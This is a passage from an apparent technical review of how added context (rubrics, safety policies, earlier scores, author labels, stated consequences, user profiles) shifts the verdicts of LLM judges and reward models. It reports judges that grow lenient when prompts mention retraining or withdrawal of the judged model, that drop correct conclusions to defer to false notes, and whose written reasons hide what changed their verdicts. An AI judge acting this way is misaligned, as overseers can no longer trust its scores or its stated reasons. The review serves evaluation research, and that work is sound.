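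One likely reason is that the rubrics told the judges little they didn't already know. A language model wrote the rubrics, and its rubric for open questions gives 45% of the weight to factual accuracy, 20% each to completeness and clarity, and the rest to language and originality. Most judges would consider these things anyway. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Murugadoss and colleagues in which the best judges did better without any instructions or rubric.

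On the edited pairs, the rubric lowered accuracy for every judge, but by more than a point only for the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues describe two biases that could cause such losses:

- Criteria loophole bias means neglecting whatever the rubric leaves out. Li and colleagues partly blame the rubric for the higher score QwQ gave to the rewritten story about a troubled woman with a blank journal. In their view, the rubric rewarded explicit emotional arcs and visible character growth at the expense of a coherent theme.
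- Criteria entanglement bias means giving similar scores on different criteria, so that a strength in one area raises the others. For example, removing repetition from a role-played dialogue should improve its score for storyline quality. It shouldn't affect the score for how well the characters match their profiles, but a judge with this bias would raise both.

In creative writing, edits designed to exploit loopholes raised scores by at least half a point in 15–29% of cases, compared with 4–19% for unaltered stories. Edits that targeted one criterion did so in 19–38% of cases. This second result is harder to interpret, because a story that really improves on one criterion may deserve a higher score.

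Li and colleagues call the loophole bias negligible in role-play, where the judge scores each dimension separately and deducts points for specific flaws. This was true of the three ordinary models, but the edits roughly doubled the share of dialogues whose scores rose substantially, from 15% to 30% for QwQ and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Precise scoring rules may help some judges more than others.

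### Requirements and lists of possible errors

The strongest evidence for adding instructions is that they can reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of four choices on 166 RAGTruth answers. The choices were whether the judge saw the question, whether it saw the source, whether it received typed requirements defining what counts as an error, and whether it was an LLM or a system built on a small model that checks if one text follows from another.

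To measure each input's contribution, they used the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which one could add them. Let v(X) be the number of false alarms per error-free answer when the LLM judge has the inputs X. With Q for the question, S for the source and T for the requirements, the contribution of the requirements is

φ(T) = ⅓[v(T) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QT) − v(Q)] + ⅙[v(ST) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(QST) − v(QS)].

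Stating the requirements removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. The source accounted for the whole improvement of about 32 percentage points in the share of errors found.

The figure of 3.59 averages over conditions with and without the source, so a judge that already has the source may benefit more or less. Stating the requirements raised the share of errors found by 1.5 points when the judge had the source and lowered it by 10.7 points when it didn't. A judge without the source finds errors mostly by making many complaints, so anything that reduces its complaints will probably also make it miss more errors.

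This was a single run with one judge and only 33 error-free answers. Kumar and colleagues had also predicted how all four factors would rank in helping to find errors, and they turned to the three-factor analysis after that prediction failed.

A longer list of things to check made the judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a taxonomy of 25 types of requirement and tested it on IFEval, where a program checks whether each instruction was followed. The share of broken requirements it found rose by 7.7 points, but its false alarm rate rose by 19 points. Balanced accuracy therefore fell by (19 − 7.7) / 2, or nearly 6 points. In a similar comparison, where the judge couldn't see the instruction, the share found rose by 4.9 points and the false alarm rate by 11 points.

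The IFEval responses averaged only 1.5 requirements each, so most of the 25 types didn't apply to any given response. A judge that goes through the whole list has many chances to find a problem that isn't there. By contrast, the requirements in the RAGTruth experiment narrowed what counted as an error. This explanation fits both results, but the experiments used different tasks and didn't test it directly.

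Even a small clarification can help. When Kumar and colleagues asked the judge whether a response satisfied every requirement in the instruction rather than whether it was good, its false alarm rate on satisfied requirements fell from 55.3% to 40.5%. But the models that revised their responses using its feedback did no better.

Adding steps to the judging procedure had mixed effects in the same study. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint, which makes the judge look for evidence, cut false alarms on RAGTruth from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only 0.5 points. But having the judge restate the rubric before assessing HaluEval summaries only repeated what was already in the prompt, and it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to about 0.645.

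### Policies the judge disagrees with

A detailed policy may have little effect if the judge has already learned a similar one. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 safety judges with and without the written safety policy, and accuracy differed by only about 0.02. A builder could easily conclude from this that the judges were following the policy well.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a neutral request for resources on self-harm. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, although following the new policies would have required changing more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

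The judges did understand the new policies to some extent. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, and their accuracy improved. Most also handled an absurd policy well, under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included Anthropic's Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which got 15–45% of cases wrong on dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport.

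Neutral labels are easy to try when a policy departs from common safety rules. Adding more explanation might not work as well, because the judges' difficulty seems to come more from their training than from an unclear policy.

### How the policy's wording and length matter

Changes that should have no effect can also alter verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. But restructuring the policy without changing its meaning affected the judges about as strongly.

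These judges seem much more responsive than those of Alloula and colleagues, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the number of verdicts that should change depends on the cases and on how far the policies differ. A switch from strict to lenient may affect many more cases than a new rule about one or two topics.

Anyone who reformats a long policy should therefore rerun the tests, even if no rule has changed. Otherwise, the new layout could raise the share of unsafe verdicts and make it look as if the system under evaluation had changed.

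Good measurements of policy length are harder to find. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that classify text under a policy the developer supplies. According to the guide *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the models can still give reasonable output with about 10,000. The guide's template includes definitions and four to six short examples, so even a policy about a page long has room for some explanation. The guide also advises against vague qualifiers such as "generally" and "usually".

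This advice is for one family of models, and the best length for another judge could be quite different. Cutting a 5,000-token policy to 500 tokens also removes rules or examples, and the judge may need some of them to decide real cases correctly.

Applying several policies at once is difficult even for models trained to read them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* tested whether models could classify each text correctly under every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. The original models that OpenAI fine-tuned to make them scored 32.5% and 32.1%.

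These figures understate how accurately models apply each policy, because one mistake makes the whole text count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would get all five right only 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show whether adding a policy makes a model worse at applying the others. That would require testing the same policies separately and together.

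### One long rubric or separate calls

A builder can put several criteria in one prompt or ask about each in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the two approaches. On RiceChem, a set of graded chemistry answers, a judge called Luna was right 77.8% of the time with separate calls and was 0.9 points less accurate with the whole rubric in one call (interval from 3.4 points worse to 1.7 points better). Over 3,434 verdicts from several datasets, the single call was 0.5 points less accurate (interval from 1.9 points worse to 0.8 points better). Separate calls therefore probably improve this judge's accuracy by no more than two points on average.

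The difference may be larger when a response has many faults. Li and colleagues gave judges role-played dialogues with up to 20 known issues. Judges that scored all dimensions together never found more than about 15. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two issues even when there were none. If that happened in each of the rubric's four dimensions, a flawless dialogue would receive four to eight false complaints.

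False alarms add up across criteria even when each call is fairly accurate. Suppose a response must pass ten criteria, a separate call checks each one, and each call wrongly fails 5% of sound responses, independently of the others. Then about 40% of sound responses (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will fail at least one criterion. A single call that returns all ten verdicts can make just as many mistakes, but if it tends to give similar verdicts on all ten, the mistakes will affect fewer responses.

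Separate calls also use more input tokens, because the judge has to read the response and its context each time. With a 10,000-token source, a 500-token response and ten 50-token criteria, a single call covering all ten criteria takes 11,000 input tokens, while ten separate calls take 105,500 in total.

For most rubrics, it makes sense to start with one call that returns a separate verdict on each criterion. If the judge neglects a criterion in the full rubric, as Xu and colleagues' judges did with conciseness, that criterion should get its own call. The prompt for that call should explain both when a response meets the criterion and when it doesn't, because a prompt that defined only correct refusals led judges to favour refusals in general. If some criteria take priority over others, code can combine the verdicts in order of priority, so the judge doesn't have to follow a procedure.

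Separate calls also let a builder give each criterion different context. Kumar and colleagues found that the source made their judge worse at finding errors visible in the output alone, so a call about grammar could leave the source out while a call about accuracy includes it. They didn't test this arrangement, and a large gain on one criterion can hide small losses on the others, so a builder who tries it should check the results for each criterion separately.

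## Earlier scores and stated consequences

Some context in a judge's prompt describes the evaluation rather than the response. A system that revises a text until it passes may leave the previous score and the attempt number in the prompt. Other prompts name the author or explain what will happen to a model that scores badly. None of this changes how good the response is, although an earlier score can be evidence of its quality.

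### The effect of an earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score pulls the next one towards it. GPT-5.2 wrote one competent answer to each of 20 tasks, which covered summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored these fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in three conditions. The judges saw no metadata in the first, were told that the answer was a revision in the second, and were also given an attempt number and a prior score in the third. The prior score was drawn at random between 0 and 3.99, because a text that had passed wouldn't be sent back for revision. Of 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

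The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in share passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
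| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the metadata. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and the shift for Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter in most uses. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Llama's scores shifted by a quarter of a point. Scores also fell less for code review, by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other three task types.

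These results don't show how much the prior score contributed, because the third condition also added the attempt number. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability that its score would start with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100%, and a prior score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9.

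Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it wasn't shown the old label and 25 when it was. For the other 219 cases, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a made-up wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Both tests used only wrong labels, so they don't measure how much correct ones would help.

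### When an earlier verdict is worth showing

An ideal judge would take a reliable earlier score into account. The scores in the main experiment were random, but the prompts presented them as genuine, so some shift was reasonable. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) makes a similar point about expert labels, which a Bayesian can rationally update on if they carry information about the source's reliability.

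Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured both the harm and the benefit of adding a note to a judge's input. Their judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code and inspect files. Each judge first gave a verdict without the note. It then judged the same work with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note's conclusion was therefore correct only when the judge's first verdict had been wrong.

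False notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then marked the work as a failure, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In 67–75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then gave it up.

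Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 18% of its correct verdicts after a false note and 30% of its wrong verdicts after a true one. If p is the share of disagreements in which the earlier verdict is right, showing it raises accuracy when

0.30p > 0.18(1 − p),

which means p above 37.5%. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time and an independent reviewer 70%. The reviewer alone is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of cases and the judge alone in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, so p is 14/38, or 37%, and showing the review makes almost no difference. A reviewer as accurate as the judge would add about two points. (This assumes that the judge always responds as it did to Brown and colleagues' confidently worded note, and never changes its verdict when the reviewer agrees.)

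Telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The instruction therefore helps only if the earlier verdict is right in fewer than about 42% of disagreements. Shah and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they warned judges about an incomplete record.

The reviewer's accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to show a review. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, argue that a source's value depends on how reliable it is relative to the competence of the model receiving it, so the same review could help a weak judge and harm a strong one.

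It also matters whether the reviewer and the judge make the same mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for k equally accurate scores whose errors have correlation ρ. Together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent scores. If a judge's repeated scores have a correlation of 0.8, two of them are worth only 2/1.8, or about 1.1. A judge that treats its own last score as a second opinion is mostly counting the same evidence twice.

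Shao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of telling the model to count each source once. Each problem gave the model six reports from two sources and stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. When a source's reports erred independently, both models followed the instruction perfectly and did worse, because it made them ignore useful evidence. These models can evidently weigh related reports when told how the reports are related, but a bare line of metadata with a score of 2.5 doesn't include that information.

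### Separating use from over-weighting

To tell whether a judge is using an earlier score sensibly, a tester can hold the text fixed, vary the score and compare the response with what an ideal judge would do. Let s² be the variance of the errors in the judge's own scores and e² the variance of the errors in the earlier scores, both estimated on labelled responses. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best weight to put on the earlier score is

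w = s² / (s² + e²).

With typical errors of 0.5 points for the judge and 1 point for the earlier score, the best weight on the earlier score, w, is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Raising the earlier score from 2 to 3 should then raise the new one by 0.2. If the new score rises by more than that, the judge is giving the earlier score too much weight. Correlated errors lower the best weight, and in this example a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to zero.

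Measuring only how the new score changes with the prior score can be misleading. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 on one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased this effect to 0.51, and a warning to disregard the metadata reduced it to about zero. But adding the metadata still lowered the average score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. Someone who varied only the prior score would have concluded that the warning worked. The test therefore also needs a version with no metadata and one with an irrelevant number in the same place, such as a ticket number.

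Varying how reliable the prompt says the source is gives a further check. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with four-option questions and a hint from a predictor described as correct with probability r. An ideal reader who believed the description would change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

log(3r / (1 − r)),

which is zero at r = 25%, the level of chance, and negative below it. The two models tested moved towards the hint even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. Raising r from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. The models gave too much weight to the hint and too little to its reliability. Both were very small models answering questions, so current judges may do better, but the same design would work for them.

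None of these checks shows whether the earlier scores in a particular pipeline help. Testing that requires running the judge on the same labelled responses with and without the pipeline's real scores, because random or deliberately wrong scores exaggerate the harm.

### Author and source labels

The effect of authorship labels is harder to study, because a judge may recognise the author's style or the author may simply write better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no set had a distinctive style. The same models then judged the sets without labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues paired its own sets with other models' sets that it had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge every set twice, once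 as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

Judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. Who had actually chosen the sets made no detectable difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered their scores for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. In a second test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score.

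A small average can also hide larger effects on individual texts. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, showed judges four human-written documents and changed only the filename. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored documents labelled "from Chen" 0.05 points out of 10 lower than the same documents labelled "from Sergey", but with the Chen label it scored one document 0.24 points higher and another 0.35 points lower.

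### Stated consequences

Gupta and colleagues tested whether judges become more lenient when the prompt includes the consequences of a score. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in all. One prompt was neutral. The others each included one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. Each also had a sentence describing the evaluation, for example as a critical safety audit, so the prompts differed in slightly more than the stated consequence.

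The clearest effect was on borderline responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. These are the shares that the judges called unsafe:

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Withdrawal | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest drop, 9.8 points, came with the prospect of wider release, which should make a judge stricter, if anything. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes makes these models avoid conflict. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since Qwen wrongly called 7.3% of the clearly safe HarmBench responses unsafe, down from 10%.

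The average effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report 2.2 to 3.5 points across HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, depending on the judge and the prompt. The averages in their detailed results for the two benchmarks are smaller, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't change.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words connected with the consequences and found none, so a reader would have seen no sign of the bias. The search isn't conclusive, because a judge could refer to the stakes in other words. The search may also have missed some of the text, since its list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

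*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that written reasons can omit what changed a verdict. The researchers labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but never mentioned dates in its explanations. Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% of its explanations and still shifted by 32 points. A small bias would be hard to spot even with complete explanations, because if six verdicts in a hundred change, each can look like an ordinary judgment call. Judging the same responses with and without the added text reveals the change directly.

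### Scoring revised texts

A pipeline that revises and re-scores a text should normally record earlier scores, attempt numbers, author labels and stated consequences but leave them out of the judge's prompt. If an earlier score is reliable enough to use, code can combine it with the new one afterwards, using a weight estimated from labelled responses. This prevents the earlier score from influencing the judge's new score and makes the weight explicit.

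If the judge sees the first draft's score when it rates the revision, a successful revision can appear to have failed. GPT-4.1's average shift of −0.41 would hide a real improvement of 0.4 points. To measure progress, the pipeline should score both versions with the same prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) makes a related distinction for systems in which several models see each other's answers. It separates the effect that shared context can have on the revised answer from the effect it can have on the judge's rating of that answer.

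If the judge still needs to know which fault the revision was meant to fix, asking it whether every figure now has a source is safer than telling it that a reviewer found the figures unsourced. Brown and colleagues found that notes asserting an error influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than notes asking it to check for one.

A second review can also be more useful when the judge doesn't know the first verdict. On the 222 compliance cases that the old classifier got wrong, asking GPT-4.1 for step-by-step analysis raised the share it corrected from 22% to 37% when it couldn't see the old label. When it could see the label, it corrected only 23%.

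## Context the evaluator was not trained on

If extra context is harmful because of train–test mismatch, any reward model trained only on requests and responses should score less accurately when it is also given a user profile or source document, whatever the added text contains. LLM judges fine-tuned on one kind of prompt can have the same problem.

### How a shifted score changes a verdict

If a reward model gives response y to request x the score r(x, y), the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

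P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose that adding context changes A's score by a and B's by b. The difference between the scores becomes

r(x, A) − r(x, B) + (a − b),

so equal shifts cancel out, while unequal ones can reverse the verdict.

For example, suppose a reward model scores two responses 2.1 and 1.6 without context, which gives the first a 62% chance of being preferred. If adding a user profile lowers both scores by 0.9, they become 1.2 and 0.7, and the chance is still 62%. If it lowers the first by 0.9 and the second by only 0.2, they become 1.2 and 1.4. The chance falls to 45%, and the model now picks the second response.

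Equal shifts still matter when a system compares scores across requests. A filter that keeps every response scoring above 1.5 would keep both responses in the example before the shift of 0.9 and neither afterwards. If each user's profile shifts the scores by a different amount, the filter will favour some users' responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Training does not prevent this, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result whatever constant the model adds to all its scores for one request.

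Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show how much such shifts can worsen selection. Six reward models each selected the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 requests. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for other responses to the same request, which left the order within each request, and therefore pairwise accuracy, unchanged. This replaced 23–50% of the selected responses and lowered their average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The worst-affected model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The subtraction caused these shifts, so the experiment doesn't show how far a profile would move the scores.

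### Judges trained with and without references

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, tested judges on input that differed from their training data only in whether it included a reference answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 examples of GPT-4 comparing two responses. One version trained without references, another with them, and a third on a mixture made by randomly replacing examples that had a reference with the same examples without one. The table shows how each version did on new pairs.

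| Reference in training | Reference in test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% |
| Yes | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% |
| No | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| Mixed | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% |

The problem, which Zhu and colleagues call "format bias," works almost entirely in one direction in the table, although they describe it as working in both. When the test included references, the judge trained without them scored 7 points lower in agreement with GPT-4 than the judge trained with them. When the test had no references, the judge trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained without.

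A judge's agreement with GPT-4 is hard to compare between tests with and without references, because GPT-4 scored most pairs differently when it saw the reference. How often a judge gives the same verdict when the two responses are swapped doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels. For the judge trained without references, that rate fell from 73.5% to 67.8% when a reference was added, and the judge favoured the first response much more often.

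Mismatch may not explain the whole fall in consistency. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues used without fine-tuning, had a similar fall, from 68.9% to 62.9%, so some of the effect may come from the reference itself or the longer prompt. Training with references fixed the problem, but possibly by teaching the judge a skill that models without that training also lack.

The judge with mixed training did at least as well as the better of the other two versions in both tests, so developers don't need separate judges for questions with and without references. The same approach might work for profiles or source documents, which are also often missing in practice.

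### Judges tied to one template

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four early fine-tuned judges on each other's tasks. Prometheus, which was trained to score single responses, had a correlation of 0.86 with the correct scores on its own test. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained on pairs of responses, had correlations of about 0.4 on that test. On JudgeLM's test of response pairs, JudgeLM was right 82% of the time. Prometheus was right 54% of the time when it scored the two responses separately and 25% when it saw them together.

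Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt also hurt JudgeLM, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 69% on its own test and from 68% to 41% on PandaLM's. The accuracy of PandaLM itself barely changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models benefit from such additions and fine-tuned judges don't, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76% to 65% in the one test where they gave it worked examples. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain that drop, since GPT-4 had not trained on one fixed judging template.

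Fine-tuned judges can also ignore what a builder adds to the prompt. Two of the four judges scored about the same on tests of factual errors whether they were given their original, general prompts or prompts about factual errors. Huang and colleagues argue that training had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size that doesn't generate text, on the same data as JudgeLM. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM. A judge that works this way has learned which responses tend to win, and it may not have learned to use anything else in the prompt.

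The damage can be limited without retraining. A fine-tuned judge's uncertainty, measured relative to its base model's, roughly indicates whether a case resembles the judge's training data. Sending the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 83% to 96%.

Newer judges vary in how well they handle changes to their prompts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that Prometheus 2 gave unexpected results with every custom prompt, so the researchers used its developers' prompt instead. By contrast, *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned judge kept its advantage over its base model when the developers rewrote the prompt in markdown, JSON and other formats. The rewrites were meant to keep the task the same, so this result doesn't show how well the judge would handle new information.

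General-purpose judges are sensitive to wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. On two of the tasks, the effect met the benchmark's threshold for mattering in practice.

Judges can also perform worse when the questions are unfamiliar. The fine-tuned judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) all did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. A new kind of context often comes with new kinds of questions, for example when a company starts using a judge on legal documents. Testing the judge on the same questions without the documents shows how much of the loss comes from the questions.

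### Reward models and unfamiliar prompts

Changes much smaller than a ten-post profile can make scalar reward models less accurate. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered test pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes added typos or paraphrased the text, and another put the better response before the request and told the model to ignore it. Leading reward models lost accuracy across the changes, sometimes falling below chance. On maths problems, swapping the layouts of the right and wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, probably because it had learned to associate one layout with correct answers.

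Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, altering the inputs now lowered accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. Most of the improvement was on kinds of change the model had not trained on, so a developer may not need to anticipate every format. Accuracy on altered chat rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, but accuracy on unaltered chat fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

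Unfamiliar context can also help a great deal. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of responses in which the right choice depends entirely on the context, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one example, the user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers the economics, and the context specifies which the user needs.

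Context made a 7-billion-parameter reward model much more accurate even before it had trained with any, and training improved it further. Without context, the model chose correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. A sentence stating what mattered raised this to 87%, and a description of the user's situation raised it to 75%. After training on similar examples, the model reached 98.5% with the sentence and 96.2% with the description. Training also raised accuracy with context from 68% to 79% on a separate benchmark that used different contexts.

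In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found a similar effect when five reward models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations. Accuracy was between 42% and 59% when the prompt was a fixed question, and between 69% and 79% when it was a request for a pleasant situation. The second prompt looks more like an ordinary request, but it also specifies what to look for, so either difference could explain the gain.

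The helpful contexts in these two studies were short and nearly stated the answer, unlike the old posts that lowered accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Pitis and colleagues also found that a reward model can keep its usual preferences even when the context includes an instruction to reverse them. They added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. On one benchmark, before training with context, the model still gave the normally better response the higher score in 50.5% of pairs, when the ideal was close to zero. Training with context lowered this to 29%, although none of the training was meant to teach this reversal.

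### Retraining with user information

If mismatch is the main problem, a reward model trained with user information should benefit from it. Ma and colleagues trained personalised reward models with five methods, each on a smaller and a larger Llama model. The training data came from Chatbot Arena, and a language model wrote a short description of each user from their past questions. The table gives average accuracy over the three topics in Personalized RewardBench, with and without the user information.

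| Method | 3 billion parameters, without | With | 8 billion parameters, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The information raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and topic on the larger model, but in only 5 of 15 on the smaller one. On the smaller model, Bradley–Terry, SynthesizeMe and PAL lost accuracy on every topic, and PAL lost the most, between 5 and 6.5 points. The smaller Bradley–Terry model without the description was the most accurate in the comparison. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, since accuracy on a single topic has a margin of error of about 3 points.

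The labels "with" and "without" are also misleading for some methods. The Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe models already received profile text in the "without" condition, and the "with" condition added the description. Their results therefore show whether the description helps a model that already has a profile. GPO offers a cleaner comparison because its "without" version received only the request and the responses. User information improved GPO's accuracy in five of six cases, with an average gain of 1.5 points across all six.

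Even GPO's result only partly tests the mismatch explanation. The models were trained on Chatbot Arena conversations and then judged answers to quite different questions, so some mismatch remained. They also received the text as fixed lists of numbers computed by a language model, whereas the original reward models received the posts as text in their prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether training on raw posts would have kept the posts from making judgments worse.

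Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, came closer to a direct test. They trained two small reward models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on prompts that contained a user's earlier choices between responses. The simulated users in the three datasets differed in what they valued. In all six comparisons, models trained with this history were more accurate on new pairs than models trained and tested without it, but only by 1.6 to 6 points.

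The models used the history heavily during training. On one dataset, it raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy only from 50% to 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts that don't carry over to new cases, such as recognising questions the user had asked before.

To check whether the models used the user's preferences, Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history. The prompt now described a user with the opposite tastes, so a model that relied on those tastes should often have changed its prediction. But the models kept 86% of their originally correct predictions. They were familiar with the format but had not learned to use the labels, which were the most important part of the history.

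The information was there to use. Wang and colleagues also developed a method that stores the user's choices in the model's weights instead of its prompt. For each past choice, it changes a weight matrix W to

W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

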